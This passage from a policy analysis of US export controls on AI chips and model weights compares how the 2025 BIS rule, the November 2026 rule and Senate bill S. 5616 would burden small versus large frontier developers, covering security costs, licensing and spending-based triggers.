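| November 2026 rule on chips | Only through the amount of computing power | Checks on a data centre's customers | The customers' and, in five countries, the chip recipient's |

None of these measures depended on company size, and the nearest substitutes were limits on training computation and chip quantities. The threshold of 10^26 training operations exempted any developer that could not afford that much computation. For chips, BIS created an exception in 2025 that let one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 Nvidia H100s, without a licence. A large company could also use these allowances if its model or order was small enough.

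One provision for chips favoured large companies. A universal validated end user could place no more than 7 percent of its total computing power in any single country outside the listed destinations. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Brazil, while a company with 5,000 could have put only 350 there. The smaller company would have done better with the exception for small orders. The percentage cap was a simple way to keep most computing power in the United States and allied countries, as BIS wanted, but it left a smaller company with too few chips for a useful data centre.

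### Four developers with the same model

Suppose four developers each train a model with 2×10^26 operations, and each model is better than any published one. Three keep their weights closed and want to put a copy in a data centre in France, a country that raises no concern itself. The table assumes that BIS has not sent any of them an is-informed letter.

| Developer | Copy in France under the 2025 rule | Copy in France today |
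|---|---|---|
| Large US laboratory with its own data centre | No licence if the data centre meets the security conditions | No licence |
| US start-up renting cloud servers | No licence if the rented facility meets the security conditions | No licence |
| Well-secured company based in Singapore | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No American licence |
| Developer that publishes its weights | No licence and no security conditions | No licence and no security conditions |

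Among closed developers, large American laboratories could comply most easily. They could use License Exception AIA, and they probably already had staff doing most of what BIS required. They could also let their permanent foreign staff work on the weights without deemed-export licences.

The American start-up could use the same exception on the same terms, whatever its revenue or headcount. But the exemption for staff covered "permanent regular employees", so a start-up that relied on short-term foreign contractors might have needed a licence before they could handle the weights, even in its own office.

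The company in Singapore could have exceeded every security condition and still needed a licence. Singapore was not a listed destination, and BIS counted the company's weights as subject to American law if the company had trained them on controlled chips. The regulation set a presumption of denial even for a copy the company meant to keep in its own French data centre, although one passage of the preamble suggested that BIS would approve such a licence.

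Yet the developer could have sent the same weights to a French bank without a licence. The exception depended on where the recipient had its headquarters and facility, and BIS did not limit it to senders based in the listed destinations. A bank with no experience of guarding a frontier model could therefore receive one more easily than its developer could open a second site.

The Singaporean company's security would have helped it obtain chips. If BIS had approved it as a national validated end user, it could have installed the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. Ordinary licence applicants in Singapore would have shared an allocation of about 50,000 for the whole period. BIS set the validated users' limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced developers to need.

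Validated users had to agree not to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the listed destinations without BIS's permission, though they could fine-tune one there using up to 25 percent as many operations as the original training took. A company based outside those destinations could pass the strictest security review in the rule and receive a large number of chips, but unlike an American competitor, it would still need permission to train a frontier model at home.

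A developer that published its weights had no obligations under the control once they were public. Until then, the model counted as closed, so sending a copy to an Indian partner for testing a month before release would have required a licence. Publication was also the cheapest way to comply, since it made all the spending on guards and audits unnecessary. Few companies that sold access to a model could afford to give it away to save that money, but a developer with other income might.

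### What changed for them in November

All four developers can now place their copies in France without permission from BIS. Training on controlled chips no longer by itself brings the Singaporean company's weights under American export law, and BIS no longer examines the French data centre's security.

Where a company is headquartered still affects whether it needs a licence for chips. Under the new requirement for Singapore, the company needs a licence for advanced chips that a neighbouring American laboratory can receive without one. This exclusion for American recipients does not depend on how good their security is. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States.

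An American start-up that only rents computing power has few direct obligations under the November rule because, as WilmerHale describes it, the burden falls on companies that supply the chips and companies that possess them afterwards, such as data-centre operators. The start-up may still have to tell its provider who owns it, since BIS expects data centres to check their customers' ownership. A cautious provider might turn away a start-up with a large Chinese shareholder, even though the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

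Many small data-centre operators fall below the threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator with fewer than about 750 H100s cannot exceed it alone, although BIS adds together the capacity of linked sites. An operator slightly above that size has to investigate its customers much as a global cloud company does, but without as large a compliance department. Legal 500 expects both exporters and operators to face heavier checks.

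An is-informed letter would be harder for a start-up to survive than for a large laboratory. Anthropic lost two models for almost three weeks but had older ones to sell. It could also assign staff to build a new classifier, negotiate with several agencies and offer the government computing power for research. A company with one model would have lost its only product on the first night. So far this disadvantage is mostly theoretical, because officials have intervened only over models at about the level of Mythos, and few small companies can train one. A letter would do little about weights a developer had already published, since the EAR generally do not cover published material.

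### What strong weight security costs

BIS did not estimate the cost of the security measures it required in 2025, but much of that cost would be the same whether a company had one foreign customer or a thousand. A facility that relied on a roving guard patrol had to staff it for 168 hours a week. Keeping even one guard on duty would take more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. The facility also needed a security operations centre, an annual assessment by an accredited firm, and a programme for detecting insider threats.

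Some security costs grow with the business, because a developer with more employees has more people to vet and one with more servers has more equipment to monitor. But having fewer customers does not make a company's weights easier to protect. A thief needs only one copy, and a two-terabyte file of weights is the same size at a start-up as at a large laboratory.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has to spend $20 million a year on this kind of protection. That is 2 percent of the annual budget of a laboratory with $1 billion to spend, but 40 percent for a company with $50 million. Most of the smaller company's customers would see no difference in the product. The larger laboratory can spread the expense over more sales, so it can charge less or spend more on its next model.

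However, the rule probably would not have applied to the second company in this example. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that could pay for such a run was not small by most standards, and the $20 million fixed cost would have been about a seventh of the cost of the run. The fixed cost would have mattered most to companies that could afford one frontier training run but not several.

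The rule could have reached smaller developers as computation became cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recall in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that critics made this objection to a California safety bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators responded by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million in computation to train. BIS set no minimum cost and relied instead on its exemption for closed models weaker than the best open model, which would have protected smaller developers only if open models kept improving.

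Even the large laboratories have claimed only limited protection. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3, the third level of its own safety scale, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic aimed the level's more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave the network, mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Meeting ASL-3 does not mean meeting RAND's SL3, which belongs to a separate scale. But if one of the best-funded developers was concentrating on non-state attackers in 2025, a small company could hardly have been expected to keep out a foreign intelligence service by itself.

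### What a cloud provider can supply

A start-up can rent secure facilities from a cloud provider instead of building its own. The provider can spread the cost of guards, penetration tests and annual assessments over many customers, so much of the start-up's fixed cost becomes a charge that rises with use. The start-up could have met the 2025 conditions for the building and most of its network by choosing a provider that complied with them.

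The provider could not have sold the start-up its ordinary shared service, though, because controlled weights had to stay on dedicated devices. The start-up would have had to pay for whole machines even when it needed only part of their capacity. This removes some of the saving that makes cloud computing attractive to small companies.

Other protections depend on the start-up. It designs the API through which customers reach the model, so it has to work out how much information each interface needs to send and help enforce that limit. It also decides which of its engineers can open the weight files. If an engineer who can download the weights loses a password, the provider's physical security may not help, because the intruder will look like an authorised user.

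BIS said only that the facility had to comply with the three paragraphs, and did not explain how a provider and its customer should divide these duties under License Exception AIA. A provider could have offered a standard package confirming in writing that it met the requirements under its control, leaving the customer with far fewer to check. Without such a package, each start-up would have had to investigate the provider's security, and a large provider has little reason to answer detailed questions from a small customer.

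A start-up that depends on another company for such facilities may be renting from a competitor or a competitor's investor. Google and Microsoft, which are among the companies best able to provide them, also develop AI models, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. Renting is still better than being unable to export, but the start-up would have less power to negotiate the price if only a few providers met the conditions.

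### What BIS counted as a burden

BIS estimated that the whole 2025 rule, including the controls on chips, would add 800 submissions, but it did not say how many would concern weights. It expected an application through its licensing system to take 29.6 minutes, a submission under a licence exception an average of 1.5 hours, an electronic export filing three minutes, and record-keeping less than a minute.

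At 29.6 minutes each, the 800 submissions would take all affected companies a combined total of about 395 hours, or roughly a fifth of one employee's working year. At 1.5 hours each, they would take 1,200 hours. Either total is very small for an industry that was spending billions of dollars.

The estimates are so low because they cover only the time that people spend supplying information to the government, which American law requires agencies to count. Completing a licence form may well take half an hour once the applicant has the facts. It would take much longer to compare a model with the best published one, find a compliant data centre and pay a lawyer to explain two contradictory passages about the presumption of denial. A large laboratory may have employees who do this work all year, while a start-up would have to hire someone or take its engineers away from developing the model.

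BIS did not study these effects on small companies. When the law makes an agency publish a proposed rule and invite comments first, the Regulatory Flexibility Act normally requires the agency to analyse how the rule would affect small businesses and to consider ways of easing the burden. ECRA exempts export controls from this procedure, so BIS stated that no such analysis was required and that it had prepared none.

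This was lawful, and it allowed BIS to act before exporters could rush shipments out of the country. But BIS gave companies four months to comply with most of the rule and a year for the security measures. It could have used some of that time to find out what those measures would cost a developer with 50 employees. In the rule's preamble, BIS considers small companies mainly as users of open models rather than as developers of closed ones.

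Small companies could send comments until 15 May 2025. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so a start-up still preparing its objections had little reason to finish them. BIS later repealed the control without publishing an estimate of what security would have cost.

### Would the conditions have entrenched large laboratories?

The argument that the rules favour large laboratories starts from the fixed cost of security. A large laboratory can easily pay this cost and then offer foreign customers a faster local service. A start-up must either spend a larger share of its money on protection or stay out of those markets. The large laboratory therefore earns more, trains a better model and widens its lead. It may also have an interest in asking for stricter conditions, since each one costs its smaller rivals relatively more.

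Most small developers would not have faced this problem, because they do not train models with 10^26 operations. Many build products on other companies' models, and BIS gave them a generous allowance for fine-tuning published ones. The main exception was a start-up that trained on large amounts of unpublished text from a closed model and had to count some or all of that model's computation as its own. The claim is therefore weak for small AI companies in general, but more plausible for the few that were trying to catch up with the leading laboratories.

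Those few could still have sold access abroad through an API without meeting any of BIS's security conditions. Distance would slow the answers slightly, which could matter for a voice assistant but hardly matters for a report that takes a minute to write. A bigger problem is that some banks, hospitals and governments will not send their data to another country. A start-up might have hoped to win these customers by installing its model on their machines.

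The 2025 rule would have given large laboratories an advantage, but a smaller one than it first appears, because it would have closed much of that market to them as well. Any developer would have faced the same presumption of denial if a Brazilian bank wanted the weights in its own building. A large laboratory might have offered instead to keep a copy in a Brazilian data centre it owned, while a start-up would have had to rent a compliant one to make the same offer.

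The strongest reason to apply security conditions to small developers is that stolen weights do the same harm whoever trained them. An intelligence service that wants a model capable of finding software flaws would sensibly steal from whichever developer is easier to rob, whether that developer has 40 employees or 4,000. Exempting small companies would show thieves which developers to target. A start-up that cannot afford to protect a dangerous model is in an unfortunate position, but the model is just as dangerous.

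This argument supports a security standard for every developer of such a model more than it supports the BIS rule, which protected only the copy sent abroad. A start-up could have avoided the expense of meeting the conditions by keeping its weights in the United States. That limited how far the conditions could entrench any developer, but it also meant that thieves could still steal weights from the least protected developers in the United States.

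The risk of theft does not justify the headquarters test either. The well-secured Singaporean company was less likely to have its weights stolen than a careless American one, yet only the American company could use the exception for its own copy. BIS could defend the difference by citing other risks, such as resale or pressure from a foreign government, but those do not depend on a company's size. The rule's text most clearly disadvantaged developers based outside the listed destinations, including large ones, rather than small American developers.

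### Technical assistance in the Senate bill

Five senators proposed a different arrangement on 19 December 2024, a few weeks before BIS published its rule. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before their developers released them. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology and hacking, if people in the United States could use them. It lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after it was introduced.

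The bill addressed weak developer security more directly than the BIS rule did. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would have had to develop or identify standards for protecting weights, and covered developers would have had to follow them and report on their progress. These duties would have applied whether or not a developer sent a copy abroad, so a start-up that kept its only copy in California would still have had to protect it.

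The director of NIST could have given developers "technical assistance" and advice on reducing the dangers of their models. This might have helped a start-up more than a grant, since experienced security engineers are hard to hire and government experts know methods of attack that private companies do not. An expert could also have told the start-up which measures to adopt first.

But the bill required developers to meet the security standards without requiring the government to help them. It said that NIST "may" provide assistance, and did not specify whether this included protecting weights or only reducing misuse. It authorised $50 million for the new review office but set none of that aside for helping developers. Only developers of models above the threshold qualified for help, but the bill counted a company as such a developer once it took steps to start training a model of that size,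 so a start-up could have received assistance before finishing its first one.

The senators considered smaller companies and included a statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", though it would not have been binding. They also gave developers some protection that applicants under a presumption of denial lacked. The office could block a model only after finding that its risks had not been sufficiently reduced. It then had to explain why and offer any technical feedback it considered appropriate, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Each stage could take up to 90 days, a delay that would be harder on a start-up with six months of money left than on a large laboratory.

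The penalties could also have been harder on smaller developers. The office could have fined a developer up to $1 million a day, with no lower maximum for small companies. At that rate, a company with an annual budget of $50 million would have lost all of it in 50 days. Officials could have imposed a smaller fine, but the bill did not require them to consider the company's size.

The bill treated developers that publish their weights much more strictly than BIS did. It defined deployment to include releasing an open-source model, so these developers would have had to test their models and submit the results like any other developer. BIS let developers avoid its requirements by publishing their weights, but the bill had no such exemption. It would also have put new costs on open developers, including universities and small companies, if they crossed the threshold.

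### Rules triggered by spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies to regulate based on a characteristic of the company instead of the model. Their example is a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. A start-up would know at once that it was exempt. By their count, only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, so officials could concentrate on companies they already know.

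Proponents of a spending-based trigger argue that it would reduce pressure towards market concentration because small companies would not have to pay for compliance. It would also avoid much of the difficulty of counting training operations. Developers sometimes restart failed training runs, for example, and it is not obvious whether the wasted computation should count. A spending total raises accounting questions too, but auditors have more practice with those.

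Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training computation still measures capability well. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models perform better when they have more computing power to work through a question, which a training threshold does not measure. A rule based on spending would cover a small model from a large laboratory, and could also cover how the laboratory protects its research secrets and vets its employees.

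The spending trigger leaves a gap in weight security. A company that spends $200 million and discovers an unusually efficient method might produce a model as dangerous as one from a company that spends $5 billion. The company that spent less would be exempt, even though a thief would have the most to gain from targeting it, because its weights would be valuable and its defences probably modest. The gap may be small while frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but it would grow if a given capability kept getting cheaper to develop.

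Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about regulating developers. Export licensing has a further problem, because the danger often lies with the recipient. A regulator cannot tell from a laboratory's research budget whether a bank in Mumbai can protect the copy it receives, and the bank might spend almost nothing on AI research.

A mixed design is also possible, in which a characteristic of a model brings its developer under rules that cover the whole company's conduct. An export authority could adapt this by requiring the largest spenders to secure all their weights, at home and abroad, and applying a separate capability test to everyone else. A start-up would then have to pay for this security only when officials had evidence that its model was dangerous enough to be worth stealing. To make that fair, officials would need to test the model and tell the company the result before it signed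 contracts with foreign customers.
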